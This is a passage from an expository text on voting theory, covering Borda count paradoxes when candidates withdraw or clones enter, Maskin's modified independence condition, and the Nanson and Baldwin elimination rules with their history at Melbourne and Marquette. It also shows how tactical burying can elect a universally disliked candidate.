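| 2 | C | X | A | B |

C wins with 13 points, ahead of B with 12, A with 11 and X with 6. Suppose X withdraws and the voters keep their order of the other three. A then scores 8, B 7 and C 6, so the order of the three reverses. C falls from first to last, even though all seven voters rank X below C.

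When a candidate withdraws, each remaining candidate loses one point for every ballot that ranked it above the one who left. The gap between two candidates therefore changes only because of ballots that ranked the departing candidate between them. If X withdraws, C loses 7 points, B loses 5 and A loses 3. Four ballots rank X below C and above A, and none rank X below A and above C, so C's 2-point lead over A becomes a 2-point deficit.

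Here are the scores for every possible single withdrawal:

| Field | A | B | C | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 11 | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| Without X | 8 | 7 | 6 | – |
| Without C | 8 | 7 | – | 6 |
| Without B | 6 | – | 11 | 4 |
| Without A | – | 10 | 9 | 2 |

A, B and C each win at least one of the smaller fields. X comes last in every field, even though it beats A head-to-head by 4 to 3. If both X and B withdraw, C beats A by 4 to 3, so A and C change places twice. Nurmi shows the second reversal using the same three-candidate election with the names A and C swapped.

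### How far can the order change?

Fishburn (1974), in *Paradoxes of voting*, described elections in which the winner on points becomes a loser once the original losers leave. His computer simulations suggested that the more extreme cases are very unlikely in practice. He returned to the subject in *Inverted orders for monotone scoring rules* (1981). Kamwa and Merlin (2015), in *Scoring rules over subsets of alternatives*, credit him with the result that, for any candidate, there is some set of voter rankings in which removing that candidate reverses the order of the others.

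A Borda winner can't come last in every one of the smaller fields formed by removing one other candidate. In the table, each candidate's scores in its three smaller fields add up to twice its score in the full field, because each of its head-to-head contests appears in two of them. With m candidates, the sum is m − 2 times the full score. The Borda winner has an above-average score in the full field, so it must also be above average in at least one smaller field, where it can't come last.

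This is weak protection for a winner. Nurmi reports another result of Fishburn's, that a Borda winner may win only one of the smaller fields that include it and at least one rival. With eight candidates, there are 126 such fields. The one it wins would be a contest against a single opponent, because a Borda winner always beats at least one candidate head-to-head.

*The Borda dictionary* (Saari, 1990) compares scoring rules by listing the rankings that a profile produces for every group of two or more candidates. A rule's dictionary is the set of all the lists it can produce. Saari proved that the dictionary of every other choice of scoring rules contains every list in the Borda dictionary and more. Any inconsistency that the Borda count can produce is therefore also possible under the others, and a single profile can produce it under all of them.

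Most other scoring rules have no restrictions. Plurality, for example, can produce any list. Even if someone chose the ranking for each group of candidates at random, some electorate's votes would produce those rankings. With three candidates, the Borda count is the only scoring rule with restrictions. With four or more there are others, but the Borda dictionary is still the smallest. For six candidates, Saari estimates that the dictionary of another typical scoring rule has about 10^54 times as many lists.

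These numbers don't measure how likely each outcome is. Kamwa and Merlin calculated probabilities for four candidates and a very large electorate under impartial culture. When the last-placed candidate withdraws, the other three keep their order in 72.0 per cent of cases under the Borda count and 51.7 per cent under plurality. Their order reverses completely, as in the seven-voter election, in 0.7 per cent of cases under the Borda count and 2.6 per cent under plurality. Kamwa and Merlin also proved that no other scoring rule preserves the order as often as the Borda count.

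Reversing all the ballots turns their figures for winners into figures for losers. These are the chances that the last of four candidates is still last after somebody else withdraws:

| Who withdraws | Borda | Plurality |
|---|---|---|
| The winner | 85.8% | 72.0% |
| The second-placed candidate | 86.9% | 75.1% |
| The third-placed candidate | 96.7% | 87.4% |

In this model, the last-placed candidate usually still loses when the winner withdraws, but becomes the new winner in 1.8 per cent of cases under the Borda count and 6.6 per cent under plurality.

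Withdrawals also matter when a committee has to fill an empty seat. Suppose voters elect the top two of four candidates and the winner then resigns. The committee could promote the third-placed candidate or recount the ballots for the remaining three and seat the top two. Kamwa and Merlin find that the recount keeps the second-placed candidate but seats the fourth-placed candidate instead of the third in 12.3 per cent of cases under the Borda count and 21.2 per cent under plurality.

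In one example with 102 voters, the Borda scores are 159 for A, 156 for D, 150 for C and 147 for B. If A resigns, the recount gives B 117 points, D 100 and C 89, so B moves from last place to first. If B withdraws instead, C scores 116, D 103 and A 87, which reverses the original order of those three. Every scoring rule gives the same orders in this election, so changing the points wouldn't avoid the problem.

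### Clones and the incentive to nominate them

Entry has the opposite effect to withdrawal. If three of five voters prefer A to B, A wins a two-candidate election. If C then enters and every voter ranks C just below B, the ballots are the same as in the five-voter election that B won by 7 points to 6.

B and C are clones in that election, because no voter ranks another candidate between them. Since Tideman's 1987 work, many theorists have required that adding a clone not change which other candidate wins, or whether the winner comes from the group of clones. The Borda count fails this requirement, which gives B's supporters a reason to nominate C.

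The size of the advantage is easy to work out. Suppose that two sides each put forward a lead candidate and some clones, and that all voters agree that the lead candidate is the best of its group. A voter on A's side ranks A first, then A's clones, then B. The distance from A to B on that ballot is the number of candidates on A's side. On the ballots of B's supporters, the distance from B to A is likewise the number of candidates on B's side. So A finishes ahead of B when

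(A's voters × A's candidates) > (B's voters × B's candidates).

Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. Counting the points by which each side's voters put their own candidate ahead of the other, A leads 3 to 2. If B's side nominates a clone, which every voter ranks just below B, B leads 4 to 3. A's side can add a clone of A to lead 6 to 4, and B's side can then add two more clones to lead 8 to 6. Each side has a reason to keep adding candidates, and the result depends partly on who can nominate more.

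A party's gain from running a clone depends on voters agreeing about which clone is best. Suppose six voters rank A above both B and C, and four rank A below both. If everyone prefers B to C, B wins with 14 points against 12 for A and 4 for C. If each group splits evenly between B and C, A wins with 12 points, and B and C have 9 each. A party therefore gains more from adding an obviously weaker candidate than from adding an equally popular one.

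### Can enough bad options elect anyone?

An option is dominated if there is another option that every voter prefers to it, and Pareto-efficient if there is not. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, points out that any Pareto-efficient option can win a Borda count if the ballot includes enough suitable dominated options.

When a new option enters and every voter ranks it just below A, A gains one point from every voter, while each rival gains a point only from the voters who rank that rival above A. If A is Pareto-efficient, then for each rival, at least one voter ranks A above it, so A gains on every rival each time such an option is added.

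Even A, the candidate whom Borda wanted to exclude in 1784, can win this way. Add two options, D and E, which every voter ranks directly below A, with D above E:

| Field | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda's election | 16 | 21 | 26 | – | – |
| With D and E | 58 | 47 | 52 | 37 | 16 |

A now wins, although A still loses to both B and C by 8 votes to 13. This doesn't contradict the rule that a Condorcet loser can't win, because A beats D and E by 21 votes to 0 and so is no longer a Condorcet loser. The guarantee depends on who is on the ballot, so adding two hopeless candidates was enough to stop it from applying to A.

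Nehring considers two cases. In the first, voters and organisers can see that the new options are slightly worse versions of A, such as the same project with some money thrown away. Anyone could predict where voters would rank them, so they give no reason to change the decision. In the second, the new options have no evident connection to A. A's better record against them might be some evidence in A's favour, but it is hard to say how much. With enough such options, the Borda count lets this evidence outweigh any majority. Nehring's objection is strongest in the first case, because the rule treats a predictable ranking as new information.

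His remedy, the Pluri-Borda rule, weights a candidate's head-to-head votes against each rival by that rival's share of first-place votes. Equivalently, a candidate's score is the probability that one randomly chosen voter prefers it to the favourite of a second randomly chosen voter, with a half counted when the candidate is that favourite. A dominated option has no first-place votes, so it doesn't affect the other candidates' scores. The rule elects C in Borda's election with or without D and E, and it elects A in the seven-voter election with or without X.

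Pluri-Borda also never elects a Condorcet loser. Nehring proves that the first-place shares are the only weights that ignore dominated options and combine proportionally when groups of voters merge. But he doesn't claim that the rule is ideal, and a small election shows why:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A leads both B and C by one vote, and B leads C by five. Each margin is multiplied by the opponent's weight, which is its number of first-place votes. The weights are 5 for A, 2 for B and 2 for C, so A scores 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4 and B scores −1 × 5 + 5 × 2 = 5. B wins although five of the nine voters put A first. B and C are clones, and without C, A would win by 5 to 4. If the two voters who put C first move B up to first place, C loses all its weight and A beats B. B then loses because two voters ranked it higher,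 which can't happen under the Borda count.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The economist Kenneth Arrow stated the general principle behind these complaints, called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires that the order of two candidates in the result depend only on how voters rank those two relative to each other. If two profiles have the same candidates and no voter's order of A and C differs between them, the order of A and C in the result must be the same for both.

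Maskin treats a candidate who doesn't run as one whom every voter ranks last, since such a candidate has no effect on the others. In the seven-voter election, moving X to the bottom of every ballot gives A 15 points, B 14 and C 13. No voter has changed how they rank A against C, but the Borda count now ranks A above C, which violates the condition.

Almost every other voting rule also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that no rule for three or more candidates can meet this condition if it also gives a consistent ranking for every possible set of ballots, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. Majority rule meets the condition, but it can produce cycles. Saari concluded in 1990 that the sensible course is to look for weaker versions of the condition, and that if any scoring rule meets such a version, the Borda count does.

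Maskin argues that Arrow's condition is too strong because it makes a rule ignore how strongly voters feel. His example has 45 per cent of voters on one side and 55 per cent on the other. Here it is with 100 voters and the usual 2, 1, 0 points (he uses 3, 2, 1, which adds 100 to each total):

| Profile | 45 voters | 55 voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, C, B | B, A, C | 145 | 110 | 45 |
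| Second | A, B, C | B, A, C | 145 | 155 | 0 |

Every voter ranks A and B in the same order in both profiles, but A wins the first and B wins the second. This violates Arrow's condition. Maskin thinks the change is reasonable because 45 voters put C between A and B in the first profile, which suggests that they prefer A to B more strongly.

The inference depends on his result about the gaps between candidates, which assumes that the candidates are interchangeable before we see the ballots. If a voter values the three candidates at 10, 6 and 1 and puts A first, the gap between A and B is 9 when C is in the middle and 4 when B is in the middle. These two cases are equally likely because the candidates are interchangeable. For any three distinct values, the gap is larger when C is in the middle.

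Maskin defends the assumption by saying that a society chooses its voting rule before it knows which candidates will stand. This defense is weaker when people choose the candidates with the rule in mind. If B's supporters nominate C because everyone will rank C just below B, then C is not interchangeable with A and B. C's place between B and A on a ballot is then a result of the nomination and doesn't show how much the voter dislikes A.

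### Maskin's weaker condition

Maskin's modified version of Arrow's condition requires the social order of A and B to be the same in two profiles if each voter ranks them in the same order in both profiles, with the same number of candidates between them. The Borda count meets this condition because that order and number determine the difference between the points a voter gives to A and to B.

His theorem says that the Borda count is the only rule that meets the modified condition and the following requirements:

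- It gives a ranking for every profile, treats all voters alike and treats all candidates alike.
- It responds when a candidate rises on some ballots, so that a rise breaks a tie in that candidate's favour.
- If separate groups of voters all produce the same complete ranking without ties, the candidate at the top of it also comes first when the groups combine.
- It is continuous, which means roughly that a small change in the shares of voters can't reverse the order of two candidates without passing through a tie.

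The third requirement, ranking consistency, is Maskin's weaker substitute for Young's consistency, and he knows of no rule in practical use that violates it. The modified independence condition is therefore the main requirement that distinguishes the Borda count from its familiar rivals.

A special case shows how. Suppose voters may cast only the ballots A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If each ballot gets a third of the votes, A and B must tie. If A were above B, equal treatment would also put B above C and C above A, which is impossible in a ranking, and the same problem would arise if B were above A. The first and third ballots both have A one place above B, so under the modified condition the rule must treat them alike when it ranks A and B. The result therefore depends only on the share of voters who cast B, C, A. A and B tie when that share is one third, B must be ahead when it is larger,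 and A must be ahead when it is smaller. The Borda count gives the same result because each B, C, A ballot gives B a two-point lead over A, and each of the other ballots gives A a one-point lead.

According to Maskin, the theorem's conditions together also imply that one voter who ranks A two places above B exactly cancels two voters who rank B one place above A, although this comparison is not part of any single condition. A critic who thinks that two votes should outweigh one, however far apart the candidates are ranked, must therefore reject at least one of the conditions, most obviously the modified one.

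### Are there other rules that meet it?

Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, shows that the modified condition isn't enough to single out the Borda count without ranking consistency. He constructs a different rule for three candidates that meets the modified condition, treats voters and candidates alike, respects unanimous preferences and responds in the right direction when a candidate rises in voters' rankings.

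The rule sorts the ballots into two cycles. The first contains A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The second contains A, C, B; C, B, A; and B, A, C. The rule calculates Borda points separately for each cycle, multiplies them by 2 plus that cycle's share of the voters, and adds the two totals. Each ballot in the larger cycle therefore counts slightly more. This weighting is compatible with the modified condition because a ballot's cycle can be identified from the order of A and B and the distance between them. A is either one place above B or two places below in the first cycle, and either two places above or one place below in the second.

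Two towns of 31 voters show the effect. The first fits Gendler's own numerical example:

| Town | Ballots | Borda scores (A, B, C) | Gendler's rule (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 19 A, B, C; 8 B, C, A; 4 B, A, C | 42, 43, 8 | 117.6, 117.5, 23.0 |
| Two | 11 A, C, B; 16 B, A, C; 4 B, C, A | 38, 40, 15 | 109.1, 108.9, 40.1 |
| Both | All 62 ballots | 80, 83, 23 | 200, 207.5, 57.5 |

Gendler's rule ranks the candidates A, B, C in each town, but B, A, C when the two towns' ballots are combined. The Borda count ranks B first in all three cases. Few people would want to use Gendler's rule, but it shows that Maskin's theorem fails without ranking consistency. If the ballots come from only one of the two cycles, Gendler's rule gives the same result as the Borda count, as Maskin's special case requires.

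Maskin's proof also depends on an infinitely divisible electorate, in which any share of the voters is possible. He left open whether the theorem holds for a finite number of voters, where continuity has no direct meaning because vote totals move in whole steps. Barokas and Nitzan (2025) extend it to that case in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, replacing continuity with an axiom that the social ranking should not be too sensitive to small changes in voters' preferences.

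### Does the condition prevent spoilers?

Maskin says that his condition is strong enough to rule out spoilers. His example uses three candidates from the 2016 Republican presidential primaries, with invented percentages. Forty per cent of voters rank them Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25 per cent rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35 per cent rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality rule with 40 per cent because Rubio takes first-place votes from Kasich, whom 60 per cent of voters prefer to Trump. With 100 voters, the Borda scores are 135 for Kasich, 115 for Trump and 50 for Rubio. No voter ranks Rubio between the other two, so Kasich would still lead Trump by 20 points if Rubio withdrew.

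In Maskin's formal definition, a spoiler changes the order of two other candidates when some voters move it from the bottom of their ballots to the top. The modified condition rules this out because a candidate at the bottom or top of a ballot is not between any two others, so the move does not change the distance between any two other candidates.

But voters can also rank a new candidate in the middle. In Maskin's example with 45 and 55 voters, B beats A by 155 points to 145 when everyone ranks C last, which Maskin treats as equivalent to C not running. When the 45 voters move C up to second place, A wins by 145 points to 110. C is then a spoiler in the everyday sense, because C has no first-place votes and no chance of winning but makes B lose by running.

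Maskin would answer that C doesn't split anyone's first-place votes and that C's position indicates how strongly the 45 voters feel. This is a reason to accept the new result, but it doesn't show that C's entry had no effect. His claim is correct about vote splitting, the usual complaint against plurality rule, but it doesn't address the usual complaint against the Borda count, that a party can help its candidate by nominating someone whom voters will rank just below that candidate.

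## Can removing low scorers round by round repair the rule?

A hopeless candidate can change a Borda result because the other candidates keep the points they earn for ranking above it. As a repair, E. J. Nanson, a professor at the University of Melbourne, proposed in 1882 striking the weakest candidates from the ballots and counting again. In the chapter *Condorcet's Practical Method*, online at the New Zealand Electronic Text Collection (NZETC), he objects that Borda's method can reject a candidate who has an absolute majority. He also writes there that every method he has described can elect a Condorcet loser, which is wrong for the Borda count.

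### Two ways to eliminate

Nanson's rule works like this:

1. Calculate the Borda scores of the remaining candidates, and the average score.
2. Remove every candidate whose score is at or below the average.
3. Close up the gaps on the ballots and repeat until one candidate is left.

Baldwin's rule changes only the second step:

1. Calculate the Borda scores of the remaining candidates.
2. Remove the candidate with the lowest score.
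3. Close up the gaps on the ballots and repeat until one candidate is left.

Candidates who last longer rank higher. If all the remaining candidates have the same score, they tie.

Neither Nanson's rule nor Baldwin's can remove a Condorcet winner. Removing other candidates doesn't change how voters rank the Condorcet winner against those who remain, so it is still the Condorcet winner in every round. A Condorcet winner always scores above the average. Nanson's rule removes only candidates at or below the average, and Baldwin's removes the lowest scorer, who is never above it.

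Nanson proves this for three candidates in NZETC's *Method Proposed* and for any number in NZETC's *Cases of More than Three Candidates*. He adds that a Condorcet loser always scores below average and so is eliminated in the first round. Under Baldwin's rule, a Condorcet loser can last longer but can't win, because it would lose the final contest.

Both rules elect Condorcet's candidate A in the 81-voter election. C's 33 points are far below the average of 81, so C is removed, and A then beats B by 41 to 40. Both rules also reverse A's win in Borda's election of 1784, which A won only because two hopeless options, D and E, were added. Nanson's rule removes D and E in the first round because their scores of 37 and 16 are below the average of 42. A, B and C then return to their original scores, and C wins.

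Nanson also proved, more generally, that if the candidates fall into two groups and every member of the first beats every member of the second head-to-head, the winner comes from the first group. Suppose l members of the first group and r of the second remain in a round. The first group's scores add up to n points for each of the l(l − 1)/2 contests inside it, plus more than n/2 for each of its l × r contests against the second group. This total is more than l times the overall average, n(l + r − 1)/2, so at least one member of the first group is above average and survives the round.

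### Where the loser ends up

These proofs guarantee more about the top of the ranking than about the bottom. In the earlier example, three voters rank the candidates C, B, A and two rank them A, C, B. C scores 8, A scores 4 and B scores 3, and the average is 5.

| Rule | First round | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Baldwin | B goes out; C then beats A by 3 to 2 | C, A, B |
| Nanson | A and B go out together | C, then A and B tied |

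Both rules find the right winner, but Baldwin's rule ranks A second even though a majority ranks A last. In the earlier election with ten candidates and 88 voters, it would also rank the Condorcet loser second, after eliminating the eight tied candidates below it. Nanson's rule always puts a Condorcet loser in the bottom group, but that group is often large. In the five-voter election, the group contains everyone except the winner, so Nanson's rule doesn't identify which of A and B is the loser.

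### How the conditions differ from Young's

Young showed that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, consistency, faithfulness and cancellation. Goto and Nakada modify these conditions to characterize the elimination rules instead. Their conditions concern the bottom group, the candidates a rule ranks last and so removes first.

| Young's condition | Its counterpart for elimination rules |
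|---|---|
| Neutrality | Unchanged |
| Consistency | Bottom consistency: candidates in the bottom group of two separate electorates stay there when the two combine |
| Faithfulness | Weak faithfulness: a lone voter's first choice is not in the bottom group |
| Cancellation | Unchanged for Baldwin. For Nanson, dummy exclusion: a candidate who draws every head-to-head contest is in the bottom group |
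| None | Bottom independence: the rule ranks the survivors as if the bottom group had never stood |

Bottom consistency has two further parts. If two electorates have the same bottom group, the combined electorate has it too. Adding an electorate in which all candidates tie doesn't change another electorate's bottom group. Nanson's rule is the only one that meets the conditions with dummy exclusion.

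Baldwin's rule needs a stronger form of bottom consistency, in which two sets of voters whose bottom groups overlap must, when combined, have exactly that overlap as their bottom group. Nanson's rule fails this condition. In the five-voter election, its bottom group is A and B. Two more voters, with the ballots C, B, A and B, C, A, give B and C 3 points each and A none, so their bottom group is A alone. The overlap is therefore A. But among all seven voters, A scores 4, B 6 and C 11 against an average of 7, so Nanson's rule removes both A and B.

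None of these conditions involves points or Condorcet winners, but Goto and Nakada prove that together they imply both the Borda scores and the guarantee that a Condorcet winner comes first.

Bottom independence is the part that covers hopeless candidates. In the seven-voter election where the last-placed X reversed the order of the other three by withdrawing, both rules remove X first and then elect A, whom they would also elect if X had never stood.

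The recount uses information that the first set of scores doesn't contain. Goto and Nakada show this with two elections of three voters each:

| Election | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Borda scores (X, Y, Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z | Y, Z, X | 4, 4, 1 |
| Second | X, Z, Y | Y, X, Z | Y, X, Z | 4, 4, 1 |

Both rules remove Z in both elections, but X wins the first and Y wins the second. When Z leaves the first election, X loses 2 points and Y loses 3, so X leads 2 to 1. In the second, X loses 3 points and Y loses 2. The result depends on which candidate the rule removes, because a big win over that candidate no longer counts.

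Dummy exclusion is the most questionable condition. Felsenthal and Nurmi, in *Monotonicity violations by Borda’s elimination and Nanson’s rules*, give an example with six voters, one for each of the first four ballots below and two for the last:

- A, B, C, D, E
- A, D, B, C, E
- A, D, E, B, C
- B, C, E, D, A
- C, E, D, B, A (two voters)

A draws every contest 3 to 3 and is the only candidate who loses to nobody. C scores 14, A, B and D score 12 each, and E scores 10. The average is 12, so Nanson's rule removes everyone except C and elects C, although B beats C by 4 to 2. Baldwin's rule removes only E, and the other four then tie with 9 points each.

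Felsenthal and Nurmi note that many authors misdescribe Nanson's rule as removing only candidates below the average. Goto and Nakada treat this version as a separate rule, the strict Nanson rule. Like Baldwin's rule, it guarantees a place in the top group to any candidate who never loses a contest and wins at least one. Like Nanson's rule, it puts any candidate who never wins a contest and loses at least one in the bottom group. Baldwin's and Nanson's rules each have only one of these guarantees.

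### More support can make a winner lose

Under the Borda count, a winner who moves up on some ballots still wins. Under Baldwin's rule this can fail, as Felsenthal and Nurmi show with an example of Fishburn's from 1977:

| Voters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 5 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 5 | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A | C, A, B |

Before the change, A scores 21, B 20 and C 19. C goes out, and A beats B by 13 to 7. Then the last two voters move A above B into second place, and the scores become 23 for A, 18 for B and 19 for C. Now B goes out instead, and C beats A by 12 to 8. Ranking A higher made A lose, because it eliminated B, whom A was already beating, and left A facing C.

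Nanson's rule elects A both times. Felsenthal and Nurmi prove that with three candidates, a winner under this rule never loses by gaining support. With four candidates this can happen, as in their example with 43 voters. A scores 84, C 67, B 65 and D 42, and the average is 64.5. D goes out, and in the next round B and C are both below average, so A wins. If five voters with the ballot B, A, C, D move A above B, B's score falls to 60. B then goes out with D in the first round, and C beats A by 22 to 21.

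These failures can't happen when there is a Condorcet winner, because both rules elect that candidate before and after the change. Felsenthal and Nurmi cite calculations for three-candidate elections with many voters under the anonymous model, where Baldwin's rule is open to such failures in 4.4 per cent of elections, compared with 5.7 per cent for plurality with a runoff. They know of no estimates for more than three candidates. They have argued elsewhere that rules with this fault should perhaps be rejected, which would rule out both repairs.

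### Combining electorates

Both rules also fail consistency, as every rule that always elects Condorcet winners must. Goto and Nakada's proof shows where they fail. In one town, four voters rank the candidates B, A, C, four rank them C, B, A and four rank them A, C, B. All three candidates tie at 12 points. In another town, three voters rank them A, B, C, one ranks them C, A, B and two rank them B, C, A. A and B score 7 each and C scores 4, so C is eliminated and A beats B by 4 to 2.

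Since the first town is undecided, consistency requires the two towns together to elect A. The combined scores are 19 for A, 19 for B and 16 for C, so C is still eliminated first. But the first town prefers B to A by 8 to 4, so B wins the final round 10 to 8. The first town's ballots are four copies of a cycle, which gives the candidates equal Borda scores only while all three remain.

### Ties

If several candidates share the lowest score, Baldwin's rule needs a way to choose which one to eliminate, and the choice can decide the election. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, B, C, four rank them B, C, A and two rank them C, A, B. B scores 11, and A and C score 8 each. If A is eliminated, B beats C by 7 to 2. If C is eliminated, A beats B by 5 to 4.

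When there are many candidates, ties can allow a very large number of elimination orders. Earlier work showed that, under Baldwin's rule, deciding whether some way of breaking ties would elect a given candidate is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022) prove in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* that the problem remains NP-hard with only eight voters. It is manageable with few candidates, because a computer can check every set of candidates that might have been eliminated so far, and ten candidates give only 1,024 sets. The difficulty therefore matters less for a public election than for a small panel ranking hundreds of applicants.

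Removing all the tied candidates at once, as Goto and Nakada do, avoids the problem. In the nine-voter example that elects B.

### Are the rules harder to manipulate?

A voter who knows all the other ballots can quickly work out whether some false ranking would make their favourite win under the Borda count. *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules*, by Narodytska, Walsh and Xia, proves that the same question is NP-hard under both elimination rules. Very few other rules are known to be this hard for a single voter to manipulate.

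When coalition members have different numbers of votes, Baldwin's rule and the Borda count are both hard to manipulate with three candidates. Nanson's rule is easy to manipulate with three, because the coalition only has to put its favourite first and try both orders for the others. It is hard with four. In the proof, the coalition's favourite P can reach the average score but can't exceed it, so P survives under Nanson's own rule only if all four candidates tie. To produce that tie, the coalition must rank each of two rivals third on exactly half of its votes. This amounts to dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, a well-known NP-hard problem.

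These results describe the worst case, and simple methods of planning a manipulation often work. Narodytska and colleagues tested some of these methods on random elections with five candidates, checking how often each found a successful manipulation with the smallest possible coalition. The most successful method found one in 75.8 per cent of elections under Baldwin's rule, 78.0 per cent under Nanson's and 99.8 per cent under the Borda count. Elimination makes manipulation harder to plan, but a coalition with a computer and full knowledge of the ballots would still usually find the best plan.

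### Black's rule

In 1958 the economist Duncan Black proposed a simpler compromise: elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. This rule never elects a Condorcet loser, and gaining support never makes a winner lose. Moving the winner up on a ballot can't turn a rival into a Condorcet winner, and it only increases the winner's lead in Borda scores.

Without a Condorcet winner, however, Black's rule can elect a weak candidate, just as the Borda count can. Suppose that five of nine voters rank A, B and C above D, and D above E, while the other four rank D first, E second and A, B and C below them. Each of the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B appears on three of the nine ballots, so A, B and C form a cycle and there is no Condorcet winner. D scores 21, A, B and C score 19 each, and E scores 12. Black's rule elects D, although D loses to A, B and C by 4 votes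 to 5. Nanson's rule removes E, whom every voter ranks below D, and then D, leaving A, B and C tied.

Young and Levenglick called Black's proposal "somewhat ad hoc" because it doesn't start from properties that an election should have. Barberà and Bossert (2025) respond in *A characterization of Black's voting rule* with what they think is the first set of axioms for it. They start from the fact that if X and Y are next to each other on every ballot, majority rule and the Borda count agree about them. If X's supporters rank Y directly below X, but some of Y's supporters rank other candidates in between, their main axiom adds the number of those candidates to Y's votes. Other axioms extend this comparison to all elections without a Condorcet winner. Critics of the Borda count will object to the main axiom because they dispute that the candidates in between should count.

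Black's rule gives even less information than Nanson's about who lost. When there is a Condorcet winner, it does not specify how to rank the other candidates. Barberà and Bossert mention ranking them by Borda score, which would put A above B again in the five-voter election.

### Building the ranking from the top

Baldwin's rule is one case of what Boehmer and colleagues call the sequential-loser method, which builds a ranking from the bottom up. The method can use any scoring rule. It removes the lowest scorer, puts it in the last open place in the ranking, recounts, and repeats. With plurality scores this is instant-runoff voting, and with antiplurality scores it is Coombs's method. Baldwin's rule is the only member of the family that always ranks a Condorcet winner first.

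The opposite method ranks the highest scorer first, recounts the ballots without it, and repeats. With Borda scores, this always puts a Condorcet loser last, because such a candidate scores below average in every round and so never has the highest score. In the five-voter election, C comes first and B then beats A by 3 to 2, so A, the majority loser, is last. This repairs the fault in the Borda ranking that matters for identifying a loser, but the method still elects the Borda winner, so it can pass over a Condorcet winner.

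Boehmer and colleagues compared these methods with Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that agrees with the most head-to-head votes. They generated thousands of elections, each with 100 voters and ten candidates, in which each ballot was a random variation on a hidden true ranking. Removing losers agreed best with Kemeny's rule about the top places, and removing winners agreed best about the bottom places. They suggest removing losers to find the best candidates and removing winners to avoid the worst. The differences were small on average with Borda scores.

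The two methods can contradict each other when there is a cycle. In the earlier cycle, two voters have the ballot A, B, C, two have B, C, A and one has C, A, B, so B scores 6, A 5 and C 4. Baldwin's rule removes C, and A then beats B by 3 to 2 and wins. Building from the top puts B first, and C then beats A by 3 to 2, so A comes last. Nanson's rule removes both A and C and elects B.

### Melbourne and Marquette

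The University of Melbourne chose Nanson's system in 1925 after a conference on its voting methods. Baldwin (1926), in *The Technique of the Nanson Preferential Majority System of Election*, describes the rules he helped draft. Scrutineers recorded the votes in every head-to-head contest in one table, so they could recount after removing a candidate by crossing out that candidate's row and column. Nanson had removed candidates in batches to save work. With the table, removing one at a time took only a few extra minutes, and Baldwin thought it more rigorous. A student society at Trinity College had already used this method.

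If two candidates tied for last place, the statute removed the one who lost their head-to-head contest. In the nine-voter example above, C beats A by 6 to 3, so A would be eliminated and B would win.

The first count, in December 1925, covered 1,550 ballots with six candidates and 688 ballots with nine. It took twelve scrutineers about 13 hours, and they spent a third of that time opening envelopes and checking names. For more than ten candidates, Baldwin recommended first reducing the field by counting first preferences, which means a Condorcet winner is no longer guaranteed to win. He thought the chance of a wrong result was too small to matter. Narodytska and colleagues report that these rules were used at Melbourne from 1926 to 1982 and at the University of Adelaide from 1968.

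Marquette, Michigan, adopted Nanson's system in 1918. Gruber (2025), in *Nanson's voting method*, explains that a first choice there was worth one point, a second choice two and a third choice three, so low totals were good. The city removed candidates with more than the average number of points, so by her description a candidate exactly on the average would have survived, as under the strict Nanson rule. Hoag and Hallett, in a 1926 book on proportional representation that Schulze quotes, knew of no other city that used the system in public elections. Wakefield, also in Michigan, adopted it but never used it because of doubts about whether it was constitutional.

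Only three elections in Marquette had enough candidates to need the count. In 1920 officials threw out at least 100 ballots that voters had marked wrongly. In 1928 Ralph Eldredge won a seat on the city commission, and Simon Anderson, one of the two candidates considered better qualified, lost. Many people believed, though nobody proved, that Eldredge's and William Janzen's supporters had agreed to rank each other's candidate second so that Anderson would be ranked third. Anderson won in 1932 and immediately moved to repeal the system, which opponents also called too complicated and too expensive. The city returned to plurality elections in 1933. In all three elections the winner also had the most first choices, so plurality rule would have elected the same people.

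## Can tactical voting elect a candidate nobody wants?

If the rumours in Marquette were true, Eldredge's and Janzen's supporters were burying Simon Anderson. Burying means insincerely ranking a strong rival lower to reduce the rival's score. The Borda count's guarantees all concern the ballots voters cast, so they may not hold for voters' sincere preferences when some voters bury a candidate.

### Thirty voters and a fourth candidate

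In an election with 30 voters and four candidates, ten voters favour A, ten favour B and ten favour C. All 30 consider D the worst, and each group splits evenly over which of the remaining two candidates to rank second. If everyone votes sincerely, A, B and C tie on 60 points each and D gets none.

Now A's ten supporters put D second and push B and C down to third and fourth place, in either order equally often. A keeps 60 points, B and C fall to 50 each, and A wins. The other two factions can use the same trick:

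| Factions that bury | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| A's | 60 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| A's and B's | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| All three | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

When all three factions bury, D wins by 20 points. Burying would have won the election for any one faction if the other two had voted honestly.

D also wins every head-to-head contest on these ballots by 20 votes to 10, although D would lose each by 30 to 0 if everyone ranked sincerely. The Borda count's guarantee never to elect a Condorcet loser applies only to the ballots as cast, and on these ballots D is the Condorcet winner. Nanson's and Baldwin's rules would also elect D, since both always elect a Condorcet winner.

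If a share q of each faction buries, D scores 60q and each of the others scores 60 − 20q, so D wins when more than three quarters of the voters bury. If 24 of the 30 voters do so, D beats each of the others 48 to 44.

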